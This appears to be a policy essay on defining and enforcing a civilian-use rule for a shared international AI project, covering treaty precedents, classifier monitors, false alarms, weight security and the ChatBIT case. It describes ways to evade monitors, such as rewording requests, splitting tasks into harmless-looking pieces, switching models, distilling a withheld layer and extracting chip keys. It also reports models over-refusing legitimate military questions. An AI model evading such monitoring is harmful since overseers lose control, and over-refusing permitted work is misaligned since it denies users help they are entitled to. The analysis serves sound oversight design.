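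An inspector can apply the user rule knowing only who the user is. This suits a project that hosts its own model, since it issues the accounts. But the rule stops an army from using the model for payroll, which is unlikely to worry rivals, and lets a civilian firm use it to design a part that an army will buy next year. "Contractor" is also an awkward term, because it covers companies that cook for a barracks or store a defence ministry's email. Members could bar only firms that earn more than, say, a tenth of their revenue from armed forces, but a large arms manufacturer could then move its requests to a civilian subsidiary. Members would also have to decide whether to count coastguards and border police, which are military in some countries and civilian in others.

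The activity rule depends on the content of a request. It works well at the extremes, such as a request to design a bomb release or one to translate a school timetable, though how reliably a classifier would sort even these clear cases is a separate problem. The software flaw, the lorries in the satellite image and the transport ministry's route for a sixty-tonne load fall between these extremes, where the rule works less well.

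The effect rule comes closest to what governments worry about, a neighbour's army getting stronger. Neither the user's identity nor the content of a request is enough to apply it. Many, if not most, AI applications meant for peaceful purposes can also be used for harmful ones, according to *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Read strictly, the rule would also forbid ordinary economic help, because cheaper steel and better motorways add to military power. The word "adds" also implies a comparison with what the army could have done without the shared model. If the army could have got the same answer from a model that anyone can download, the shared model added nothing, but no log of requests would show that.

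Diplomats have not agreed on where civilian AI becomes military. Boulanin and colleagues report that the talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact largely left out the weaponisation of civilian AI because military AI was beyond their scope. The long-running talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on AI developed for armed forces. A shared project would have to look for a definition of military use in other fields, where states have been sharing sensitive technology since the 1950s.

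### Pledges about a project's own work

CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, has one of the plainest pledges against military work. Under the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), it must have "no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. The member states decide what this allows, through their delegates on a Council that sets policy and approves programmes. Each state has one vote, and new programmes need the support of two thirds of all members.

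None of the CERN convention's twenty articles is about inspection, and inspectors would have little to check, because the convention limits CERN to a short list of activities, mainly building and running particle accelerators and doing the related physics. A weapons programme would need staff, equipment and a budget, and the Council controls the budget.

The pledge covers CERN's own work, not what others do with the results. A government weapons laboratory can read a CERN paper as freely as a university can. A shared AI project could make the same kind of pledge by promising never to train a model to a military specification, and members could check this by approving each large training run. Such a pledge would be worth having, but it would not restrict an army that used the finished general-purpose model. CERN's duty to publish also reassures members that nobody is doing secret work, but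 publishing an AI model's weights would make the model available to every army.

The European Union has a similar pledge for Horizon Europe, its research funding programme. The 2021 regulation behind the programme requires the research to focus exclusively on civil applications, and applicants declare in their proposals that it does. The test is therefore what researchers intend when they apply. They can honestly declare a civil purpose for a better battery that later ends up in a military drone. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the rule so that the programme's fund for start-ups could also back technology with military uses.

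### Intelsat banned some military uses and carried others

Intelsat is a closer comparison, because its members used the shared system every day. The US Defense Department, which wanted to use the network for all but its classified traffic, influenced the choice of satellite. Forethought explains that the military wanted geostationary satellites, which stay above the same point on the equator, because they work with simple ground stations that troops might be able to carry. The US government successfully pushed for this design, though it also had civilian reasons, including cheaper coverage of developing countries. The system would therefore have breached a strict effect rule before it began operating.

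Intelsat's members wrote a military exclusion into their permanent treaty, the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), but it covers only specialised services. These include radio navigation, weather observation, space research and surveys of the earth's resources. Members could use the satellites for them "other than for military purposes". The treaty has no such restriction on public telecommunications services, which Intelsat was to offer without discrimination. Those include telephone calls, telex, fax, data, the relaying of television programmes and leased circuits for any of these. An army could therefore lease a telephone circuit but could not get a military navigation service from Intelsat.

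The treaty also required the Assembly of Parties, in which each member state had one vote, to authorise specialised services at the planning stage, so the Assembly checked a declared plan while it was still easy to refuse. Intelsat and the applicant then signed a contract. If a service needed extra hardware, the Assembly had to approve it before anyone started buying, with advice from Intelsat's board on costs, benefits and technical problems.

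Public services had no equivalent check. In *The Concept of "Peaceful Purposes"/"Peaceful Uses"* (2003), the lawyer John Gantt explains that each country's own law determined what its operator could send. Public traffic included both private and government communications, and Gantt adds that the technology carrying them made it impossible in practice to tell one from the other.

The US military used Intelsat from the start, according to Anderson and Dooley's *Information Operations in the Space Law Arena*, a chapter in a US Naval War College series. They cite a legal opinion in which COMSAT, the American company in the consortium, concluded that apart from the limit on specialised services, nothing in the treaty "prohibits or discourages" use for US national security or intelligence. COMSAT had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, but the wording of the treaty supports it.

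A shared AI project could copy this division. Ordinary access to the model would be open to everyone, including soldiers. Special services, such as fine-tuning on a customer's own data, dedicated computing capacity or a copy of the weights, would need advance approval and could not be for military purposes. The project would then have to judge a few dozen applications instead of millions of requests. But ordinary access to a capable model is far more useful to an army than an ordinary telephone circuit, because the model can help staff officers write a plan, while the circuit only carries it. A shared AI project that left its basic service unrestricted, as Intelsat's members did, would therefore give armies much more than communication.

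### "Peaceful" can mean two things

Other agreements avoid the word "military" and require "peaceful purposes" instead. The phrase became prominent in early UN resolutions on space, which Anderson and Dooley say never defined it. It also appears in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, and lawyers have disagreed about its meaning ever since. Some take "peaceful" to mean non-military, which would exclude armed forces altogether. Others, along with the United States, take it to mean non-aggressive, which would let armed forces do anything international law permits, including preparing for self-defence.

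One argument for the non-aggressive reading is that the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence, which Gantt argues implies a right to keep armed forces ready to exercise it. Another is that Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies "exclusively for peaceful purposes", but bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbits around the earth. On this view, reconnaissance satellites are allowed in those orbits.

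The same article also offers some support for the other side. It forbids military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon, with no exception for defensive ones, so "peaceful" there seems to mean something close to non-military. Yet it expressly allows military personnel to do scientific research there, so Article IV has an activity rule rather than a user rule. Compliance with its list of forbidden activities would also be much easier to check than whether a use is "peaceful", because an observer could see a base or a weapons test.

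Gantt also cites governments' use of Intelsat to send military messages, which he takes as a sign that they accepted the non-aggressive reading. This evidence is weaker than it looks. If nobody could tell government traffic from private traffic, other members may have failed to object because they didn't know what the satellites were carrying. The Intelsat treaty also never used the phrase "peaceful purposes".

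Reading "peaceful" as "non-aggressive" restricts a military very little. The United States created the Space Force, a military branch for operations in space, in 2019. War on the Rocks reports that the Space Force's June 2020 doctrine acknowledges that the use of space is for peaceful purposes.

### Inmarsat and the space station

Inmarsat, which began in 1979 as a satellite service for ships, promised in its founding convention to "act exclusively for peaceful purposes". Inmarsat itself decided what this meant for customers, and later changed its interpretation. Auckenthaler (1995), then its general counsel, explains in *Recent Developments at Inmarsat* that it once barred ships involved in armed conflict from using the service, except for distress calls, safety messages and other humanitarian purposes. By 1995 it also allowed forces acting under the UN Security Council to use it, even while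 they were fighting.

An operator could mostly apply the earlier interpretation. Each Inmarsat terminal was tied to a customer, and whether a ship is taking part in a war is often public knowledge. Only the humanitarian exception required anyone to know what a message was about. Under the later interpretation, a frigate could send the same request for fuel on Monday and Tuesday and be in breach only on Monday, because the Security Council had authorised its mission overnight. A monitor could handle this by keeping a list of authorised missions. But if "peaceful" also covered self-defence, as Anderson and Dooley think it does, the monitor would have to judge which side in a war was acting lawfully. It couldn't rely on governments' own descriptions, since they seldom call their own wars aggression.

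Governments supervised Inmarsat by licensing the ground stations in their territory, appointing the companies or agencies that ran the service, and meeting in an Assembly that reviewed whether the organisation's activities fitted the convention. They supervised the organisation without reading ships' messages. In 1999 the business passed to a private company, which promised in an agreement with the remaining intergovernmental body to act only for peaceful purposes. Anderson and Dooley report that Inmarsat's Assembly regarded this promise as political, with no mechanism for enforcing it. COMSAT's general counsel could not foresee anyone invoking it to refuse service to the US Defense Department.

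The partners in the International Space Station never agreed on what "peaceful" allowed, so they agreed on who would decide. The treaty text, reproduced in Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), lets the partner that provides a part of the station decide whether a proposed use of that part is peaceful. The United States decides for its laboratory and Japan for its own. A partner cannot use this power to cut others off from resources such as those the station's infrastructure supplies. Each partner judges for itself whether a use of its own part is peaceful, but all the partners must consent before an outside user is admitted.

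Petras, in *Military use of the International Space Station*, finds that the partners still disagree under this arrangement about what "peaceful purposes" permits on board. He expects more trouble as companies do commercial work there that has military value. He also quotes a warning that a civilian crew could take photographs of great military value from orbit, and that outsiders could not know how much of this a mission was doing without access to its flight data and the images.

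If a shared AI project copied the space station's clause, each host country would decide what counted as peaceful use of the data centres on its soil. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would decide this for half of the data centres. That might get a treaty signed, but it would give the other members no independent reason to believe that the model was not being used for military purposes.

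### A definition a monitor could apply

A usable definition would combine a rule about who may use the models with a short rule about what they may be used for, and would use the word "peaceful" only in the preamble. Nuclear safeguards have the advantage of a physical material to account for, and the wording of a civilian-use rule would need to be as close to that concrete as text allows.

The user rule could use a published list of excluded bodies: armed forces, defence ministries, military intelligence agencies and named companies. Members would argue about the names, but they could do so at an annual meeting, and the monitor would not have to decide who counts as a contractor each time a request arrived. The activity rule would apply to every account and cover work that is clearly military from the text, such as designing a warhead, choosing targets for an attack or drafting orders for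 a combat unit.

Members could borrow a step from Intelsat and require a ministry to register work that might count as military, such as analysing satellite images of a port, and say what it was for. Other members could object before the work started. The monitor could then compare the ministry's requests with a specific description, which is easier than deciding from scratch whether each request is military. However, the description would include only what the ministry chose to declare.

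This definition would bar an army from using the models for payroll, which would do little harm because it can buy payroll software elsewhere. Peacekeepers would have to get translations from the mission's civilian staff or ask for an exemption. Each exemption for harmless work gives soldiers a legitimate account, and then only the activity rule prevents them from using it for something else. AI companies also have to choose whether to exempt harmless work when they write usage policies for military customers.

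A monitor that checked only for excluded users and openly military requests would allow much work that is useful to an army. A civilian cyber agency could use the model to find software flaws and then give them to the army. The monitor would also allow the design of an ordinary rotor blade, a count of lorries at a port that never mentioned a target, and a transport ministry's freight plan. It could truthfully report no violations while the model was making an army stronger.

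How much that matters depends on what the members fear. The definition covers much of the risk if they mainly worry about an army using the shared model directly to choose targets or run operations. It covers very little if they fear that a partner will build up a secret stock of software flaws, because the requests could come from a civilian account and look like ordinary security work. Only a ban on all cybersecurity work would cover those requests, and it would also stop hospitals and banks from using the model to protect their systems.

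## Whether a classifier can recognise military use

A project can check for excluded users when it issues accounts. Banned activities are harder to detect, because software has to determine whether each request is for, say, a list of targets. AI companies already use inference classifiers to stop their models from helping people make weapons, and they have published figures on how well these work. No published test appears to measure how well classifiers tell military from civilian use, so the best evidence comes from tests of classifiers that do something similar.

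### From a written rule to a flag

A classifier can read the user's request, the model's answer or both. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, at first used one classifier for requests and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers got past this pair with wording that looked harmless when the request or the answer was read alone. Anthropic's newer design checks the answer against the request while the model is still writing. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the old design and 2 in 226,000 on the new one, about half the rate.

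A classifier can also use the numbers that a model computes internally as it writes. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a score. It needs almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the numbers. But engineers fit a probe to one model, so they might have to fit a new one for every derived model.

To train a classifier, the developers first write a rule that describes permitted and prohibited content. A language model then produces example conversations of both kinds, and the developers train the classifier to tell them apart. For a civilian-use rule, the examples might include a request to rank air-defence sites for attack, labelled prohibited, and one about a crop survey, labelled permitted. The classifier can learn only distinctions that appear in the text it is given, so more training would not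 help it tell the crane company from the tank brigade.

The trained classifier gives each exchange a score, and the developers choose the score above which it raises a flag. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent requests. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on Anthropic's system, the researchers tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks within set limits on false alarms. Under one of these limits, false alarms on ordinary multi-turn conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point. Members of a shared project would have to negotiate the threshold, and the inspected state would probably want a higher one than its rivals would.

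A system can refuse a flagged exchange immediately or examine it more closely. In Anthropic's latest system, a probe checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides the outcome. In a trial on real Claude traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent.

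Scher and Thiergart would adapt this kind of filter for a treaty, with a multinational panel to review what it flags. They estimate that running the filter would take less than a tenth of the computing needed to run the model, which looks like a safe estimate. The first version of Anthropic's system added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Cunningham and colleagues report that their latest version uses 3.5 per cent as much computing as its predecessor, so it probably adds only around 1 per cent.

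The panel is a weaker part of the plan. Scher and Thiergart say it is critical to have some check on the flagged requests, because the classifier will probably not be perfectly reliable. But they also expect that, for political and security reasons, it will be hard to let anyone read those requests without leaking secrets.

### What repeated chances are worth

Their hope that a weak classifier might be good enough rests on repetition, and a short formula shows how much repetition can do. Let f be the share of records that the monitor checks, s the classifier's sensitivity and k the number of violating requests. The chance of catching at least one of them is

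detection = 1 − (1 − f·s)^k

Suppose the monitor checks 10 per cent of records and the classifier flags half of the violations in them. Each violating request then has a 5 per cent chance of being flagged. A brigade's supply staff might send 60 such requests in a morning, and the chance that at least one would be flagged is about 95 per cent.

For a task that takes only five requests, the chance of detection falls to 23 per cent. Checking every record instead of a tenth of them would raise it to 97 per cent, so an AI monitor's ability to read every record matters most for small, decisive tasks.

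The formula assumes that each miss is independent of the others. Real misses tend to cluster, because whatever makes a classifier miss one request will also make it miss the next. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a government has found a way to word its military requests so that the classifier never flags them, and that otherwise the classifier flags them all. Its average sensitivity is still 50 per cent, but the chance of detection after 60 requests is only 50 per cent, and it would be no higher after 6,000. A government could also divide a large task into requests that each look harmless, and the classifier's sensitivity to all of them may then be close to zero.

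The testers in Anthropic's experiments were looking for this kind of repeated miss in the form of a "universal jailbreak", one approach that gets most of a set of banned questions past the filter. Cunningham and colleagues also compared how different monitors scored the same attacks. Two classifiers of the same kind agreed with each other more than a classifier agreed with a probe, and combining a classifier with a probe gave the best results. Members of a shared project could therefore run several monitors built in different ways. This would reduce the misses caused by one monitor's blind spots, but not those caused by missing context.

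### False alarms

Suppose users send a shared model 100 million requests a day, and 1,000 of those requests break the rule. A classifier with 95 per cent sensitivity flags 950 of the violations. If its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, it also flags about 100,000 permitted requests. The panel receives roughly 101,000 flags, and fewer than one in a hundred is a real violation.

This happens even with a very good classifier, because violations are so rare. If each reviewer worked eight hours a day and spent one minute on each flag, the panel would need about 210 reviewers. If reviewers also had to look at earlier requests, and each flag took ten minutes, it would need about 2,100.

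A second classifier could remove much of this work. If it filtered out 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept 95 per cent of the true flags, the reviewers would see about 1,900 flags a day, and nearly half would be true. But it would have to detect something that the first classifier missed.

False alarms also weaken the argument from repetition. Scher and Thiergart argue that finding even one violating request would be serious. But a member that never broke the rule and sent 10 million requests a day would still produce 10,000 flags a day at this false-alarm rate, so a flag alone is weak evidence of a violation and somebody has to confirm it. If reviewers recognise only half of the true flags, the 95 per cent chance of detection in the first example falls to 78 per cent. If they can't recognise any, because the flagged requests could just as well have come from a crane company, it falls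 to zero.

### Tests on weapons content

The closest thing to a government test of such a classifier was for nuclear weapons. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear arsenal, spent a year probing Claude for dangerous knowledge. It then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. In 2025 Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, and the two organisations tested it on invented prompts because the NNSA could not share its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Two member states would face much the same problem if they tested a classifier together.

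The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. However, the test included too few harmless prompts to show that false alarms are rare. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 test prompts, and Anthropic's three percentages imply that only about a quarter were harmless, or around 80 out of 300. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 or 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still have about a one in twenty chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. To show a false-alarm rate as low as 0.1 per cent, the testers would have needed about 3,000 harmless prompts and no errors.

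The classifier began raising false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's testers, who didn't know it was running.

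Cunningham and colleagues provide the best evidence on deliberate evasion. Testers in a bounty scheme spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get a model guarded by a classifier to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They found one serious weakness after 30 hours of work, but no approach that got all eight answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. That is a strong result, but a government could spend far more than 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the scheme had already found universal jailbreaks for the classifier's previous version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

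Anthropic's testers could tell at once whether an attack on the classifier had worked. Scher and Thiergart propose that a treaty classifier hide its verdicts, which would make it harder to attack than Anthropic's.

The low rate of false alarms may be harder to reproduce. Few Claude users ask anything resembling a question about making nerve agents, so a classifier can flag 0.05 per cent of traffic and disturb almost nobody. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did. A civilian-use rule would cover subjects much closer to ordinary work, and its false alarms would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as aircraft designers, coastguards and staff who protect hospital networks.

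In chemistry, a filter can partly avoid this problem by handling two simpler tasks separately, identifying what the user wants to do and which molecule the request concerns. *ChemGuard-MS* (2026) describes a system that does this, and it identified the action correctly in 99.25 per cent of 31,488 test cases. Of 2,624 requests that combined a single operation with a compound from a risk group, the system blocked 2,464 and sent the other 160 to review. It allowed about three quarters of the matching requests about reference compounds without restriction.

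That method depends on knowing which compounds are dangerous, just as the nuclear classifier depends on the NNSA's list of signs. No such list exists for roads, lorries or satellite images. OpenAI's biology filter starts with an even simpler check of whether the conversation is about biology at all. A civilian-use monitor that started by checking whether a conversation was about armed forces would let the transport ministry's freight plan through without examining it further.

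### Tests with military material

Much military work done with a language model looks like office work. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, conclude that the ability to summarise and generate text directly supports many military applications. A classifier therefore can't rely on spotting weapons, and it can't simply look for military words either. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) notes that early versions of a Google tool for detecting toxic comments gave higher scores to comments that merely mentioned words such as "Muslim" or "gay". A classifier trained carelessly on military examples could make the same kind of mistake with "regiment" or "artillery" and flag historians and novelists.

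*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest published measurement. US Army veterans wrote 221 questions that soldiers might realistically ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. Across the 31 public models tested, refusal rates ranged from about 26 per cent to 98 per cent.

These figures are weak evidence of how well a classifier would recognise military use. A model may refuse a question about explosives because of the topic, whether or not the user is in the military. The veterans chose questions that models were likely to refuse, which leaves out most of the supply, payroll and planning work that staff officers do. There was also no matching set of civilian questions, so nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate. The wide spread between models does suggest that an ordinary model's refusals would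 make a poor monitor, because one supplier's model would answer most of the 221 questions and another's would refuse almost all of them.

FitzGerald and colleagues had a related problem when they used an AI model to mark the answers. When the model worked alone, it often marked complete answers as refusals, typically because the content triggered its safety training and it misinterpreted the task. They solved this by first searching the answers for phrases such as "I can't" and giving the model only the answers that contained one. A state that built its treaty monitor from a commercial model would need to check for the same fault.

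The military benchmark *ARMOR 2025* (2026) uses 519 prompts to test whether 21 models follow the law of war and related doctrine. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests the tactical decisions of nine models in 136 scenarios from wars since 1945. In both, the tester already knows that the setting is military, so neither tests whether a classifier can recognise military use.

Any figure for how well a classifier enforces a civilian-use rule is a guess until somebody runs a proper test, which would not be hard to design. Army logisticians and civilian hauliers could each write several thousand real requests about routes, fuel and spare parts, and the classifier would have to sort the military requests from the civilian ones. Other sets could cover satellite images, software flaws and drone parts, the cases on which the definitions in the previous section disagree. The testers would report sensitivity and false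 alarms separately for each subject, because a good score on targeting could hide a very poor one on freight. They would then have a team acting as a cheating government rewrite the military requests, and run the test again.

### How companies have found military work

Companies have caught real users doing military work, which is evidence that no benchmark provides. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni group used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of its requests, and the group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. One of the users in China built software for jamming radars and choosing which air defences to attack first, and partway through changed the default scenario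 to 12 targets in Taiwan.

Anthropic attributes most of these discoveries to its own investigations into suspected weapons work, and doesn't credit a classifier alone with any of the six. In the Taiwan case, account details and content that its safeguards had flagged pointed to Chinese military research institutes. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as the ways the company finds misuse. Since these cases, it has added classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development.

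In four of the six cases, the users were building software for weapons or targeting, which even a narrow activity rule would ban. They tried to hide this by splitting the work across many sessions, and the Yemeni group also concealed its goals and the products the software was for. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to find suppliers and write requests for quotes for goods that included magnetometers and oxygen systems. Anthropic says this kind of activity is particularly challenging to identify because the requests seem "individually mundane". But the buyer also had Claude write briefings to a director, which revealed much more than the requests did because they described the purchases as a way round European trade controls.

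OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), on covert political campaigns, describes accounts that posted under false identities and also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports explaining how the operation worked. The Russian buyer and these accounts support the argument from repetition, since both gave themselves away in routine paperwork. But none of these users had signed a treaty that told them to expect monitoring. A government that knew about the monitor could order its staff to write such reports without AI.

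It could also use another model for the part of the work that would reveal a military purpose. The Chinese user with the Taiwan scenario ran a second model on an internal network alongside Claude. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), people behind such operations may use different AI models at different stages. A shared project's monitor might then have access only to the parts of a military task that look harmless.

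The companies' reports can't be used to calculate sensitivity, because nobody knows how many operations went undetected. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable, so they aren't representative even of the misuse it found.

In one case, Anthropic could not determine the purpose of a request even after investigating it. In May 2026 its biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The researchers appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute, so Anthropic investigated further. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, said it did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot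 reliably identify intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that doing so also requires information about accounts and institutions.

### What accounts and patterns of use add

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes that a classifier should only sort answers into subject categories, and that the system should then check whether the user holds the credential for that category. A classifier that infers purpose from the conversation relies on evidence the user controls, since a user can claim any purpose. An identity check or a professional certificate is harder to fake. Nobody has built the full scheme, but basic identity checks cost less than two dollars per user, and Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring credentials for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85 per cent of queries.

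Checking users' credentials would work better for controlling access to dangerous biology than for enforcing a civilian-use rule. A biosafety certificate shows that its holder has training and a suitable laboratory, but no certificate can show that a transport planner will not pass a freight plan to the army. Credentials could still keep soldiers from opening accounts in their own names, and they would let the project limit help with sensitive subjects, such as software flaws, to a small group of users whom it watches more closely.

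Checking identities is also harder for inference than for training. Ansari notes that the customers for big training runs are few and easy to identify, while inference involves huge numbers of small requests, many of them written by other programs. An account may belong to a middleman. Anthropic found one that resold access to more than a dozen unrelated customers. It also found that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, was silently passing its own customers' requests to Claude, including those of a user who probably had links to the Chinese military. A shared project could forbid resale, but a ministry that quietly let the military's general staff use its account would create the same problem.

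Patterns across many requests can reveal what an account name does not. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes accounts whose location and nationality the company could not determine, but whose behaviour matched known North Korean schemes to get remote jobs under false pretences. Patterns can also clear people of suspicion, as the summaries of the Middle East conversations did. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so an inspector who treated every such institution as a violator would have been wrong most of the time.

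For a shared project, the most useful comparison may be between a ministry's requests and real-world events. If a transport ministry's questions about heavy loads doubled during each army exercise, an inspector would have reason to ask why, even if no single question looked suspicious. The ministry might have a good answer, since large exercises close roads and civilian lorries must take other routes.

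## Whether every copy of the model can be accounted for

An inspector can compare a transport ministry's requests with the army's exercises only if those requests pass through the monitor. If the army runs a copy on its own machines, the share of that copy's records checked (f in the detection formula) is zero, so the chance of catching a violation there is also zero, however good the classifier is and however many requests the army makes.

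Inspectors can't detect a copied model by looking for a shortfall, as they can with diverted uranium, because copying its weights leaves the original intact. Outside surveillance doesn't help much either. Harack and colleagues note that intelligence can reveal the broad outline of a state's computing, such as heavy investment in chips or power supply, but that states can't reliably learn the details. A few racks of chips in an army basement would not stand out. The project therefore has to control where the weights go or make stray copies useless.

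### Four ways to keep track of the weights

Scher and Thiergart describe four methods and rate all of them as medium feasibility. Their time estimates date from November 2024 and are rough.

| Method | What inspectors would keep track of | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the weights in a few guarded data centres | The buildings | 1–5 years |
| Encrypt the weights so that only certain chips can read them | Those chips | 2–4 years |
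| Split the model and run one essential part in a monitored centre | Traffic through the centre | 1–5 years |
| Restrict nearly all AI chips | The world's AI chips | 2–6 years |

Guarded data centres have an advantage against theft because a model's weights are much bigger than its answers. A model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte if each weight takes one byte. Ten million answers a day, at four kilobytes each, come to 40 gigabytes. If the project capped outgoing data at 10 per cent above that, a thief using all the spare capacity would need 250 days to get the whole file out. Scher and Thiergart list limits of this kind among the ways to secure a data centre that several states have to trust.

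A cap on network traffic does not stop an insider from carrying out a copy of the model on a disk. Scher and Thiergart suggest that other countries help run the security to guard against this.

Hackers are also getting better tools. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network in every completed run. The network had stronger security controls than an earlier test network and no deliberately planted way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

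The test was easier than stealing a leading model's weights would be. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But a state that held the weights of a comparable model could remove that model's safeguards too, and at $50 an attempt it could try thousands of times. Forethought's draft treaty defines a "secure" model as one that nobody can steal even with a state-level cyber attack, an already demanding standard that the new models make harder to meet.

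Encryption could make a stolen copy of the weights useless. Each approved chip would hold a private key, a secret number that should never leave the chip, and the project would encrypt the weights so that only chips with the right keys could read them. Inspectors would then have to track a known set of chips, which is much easier than searching for a file.

The method's weak point is the decryption key stored in the chips, because one extracted key might be enough to decrypt the whole model. Scher and Thiergart think the method is unlikely to withstand physical attacks unless manufacturers harden the chips substantially. A state that hosted thousands of chips could take a few apart to look for a key, report them as faulty, and try again with others if it failed.

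A possible defence is a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. This is a secure processor attached to an AI chip, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. According to the *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024), such a device could require anyone exporting weights from the chip to encrypt them. The report describes some version as technically feasible, but says more research is needed.

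Under MacAskill's 2026 plan, the project would, if technically feasible, encrypt the model's weights and give each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed. MacAskill suggests nine founders, so the United States would need five others to agree, and any four founders could block decryption. This is meant to stop the United States from taking over the project once the project has built AGI. Cryptographers have known since 1979 how to split a key so that any six of nine holders can rebuild it while any five learn nothing.

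But this lock protects a model only in storage. Chips need the decrypted weights to answer requests, so the weights are exposed to whoever controls the machines for as long as the service runs, perhaps for months. A host state that copied them from memory would not need a second vote to use them, and the founders' shut-off switches would not delete its copy. The project could reduce the exposure by decrypting the weights only inside hardened chips, but then the founders' votes would protect the model only as well as the chips did.

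**Splitting the model** would leave no member with a complete copy. A member could keep most of the weights and do most of the computing at home, but every request would pass through an internationally monitored centre that held an essential part, such as one of the model's layers. The model would not work without the centre, so the centre's monitors would know about every use. Scher and Thiergart, who call this idea speculative, point out that the member's own data centres could even be secret.

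A member that wanted to run the model without the centre would try to train a replacement for the missing layer. Its ordinary requests would supply the training data, because it would see the numbers it sent to the centre and the numbers it got back. Ten million requests a day, each with 500 words or parts of words, would provide five billion matched examples daily. Scher and Thiergart say the method works only if this kind of copying is very difficult. The centre could hold more layers, but it would then have to do more of the computing, and the method's main attraction is that the centre does little.

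The centre would also receive intermediate numbers instead of readable text. A linear probe, which scores a model's internal numbers, might still work on these, but a text classifier would not. Scher and Thiergart suggest that members also send the text, and that the centre re-run a small fraction of requests to check that the text matches the numbers.

**Restricting nearly all AI chips** would leave a stray copy with nothing to run on. If almost every chip carried a device such as a FlexHEG, an international authority could allow the chips to run only approved models. Scher and Thiergart think this control might be feasible but very difficult if running the model takes more than about 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible if the model runs on consumer hardware.

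Consumer hardware might run the model slowly. This would limit drone operation more than planning next week's fuel deliveries, where an officer can wait an hour for an answer. Scher and Thiergart conclude that chip restrictions could build confidence but would be unlikely to provide strong guarantees, because it is difficult to cover every chip.

### Fine-tuning and the Llama case

Even a perfect count of the original weights would miss models that people had made from them. In the best-known military example, researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, fine-tuned a version of Meta's Llama to answer military questions. They described the model, ChatBIT, in a June 2024 paper. Meta had published Llama's weights under terms that banned military use. After Reuters reported on the paper that November, Meta said the use was unauthorised,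 but it had no way to take the model back. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service.

Three days after the Reuters report, Meta changed its rules to let US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors use Llama, and offered it to similar agencies in the other Five Eyes countries. This change would not have stopped ChatBIT. The ban still applied to the Chinese army, but it had had no visible effect there.

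ChatBIT's use of Llama became known because its makers named the model in a published paper, not because a monitor detected it. An army that wanted to hide the work would not have named the model.

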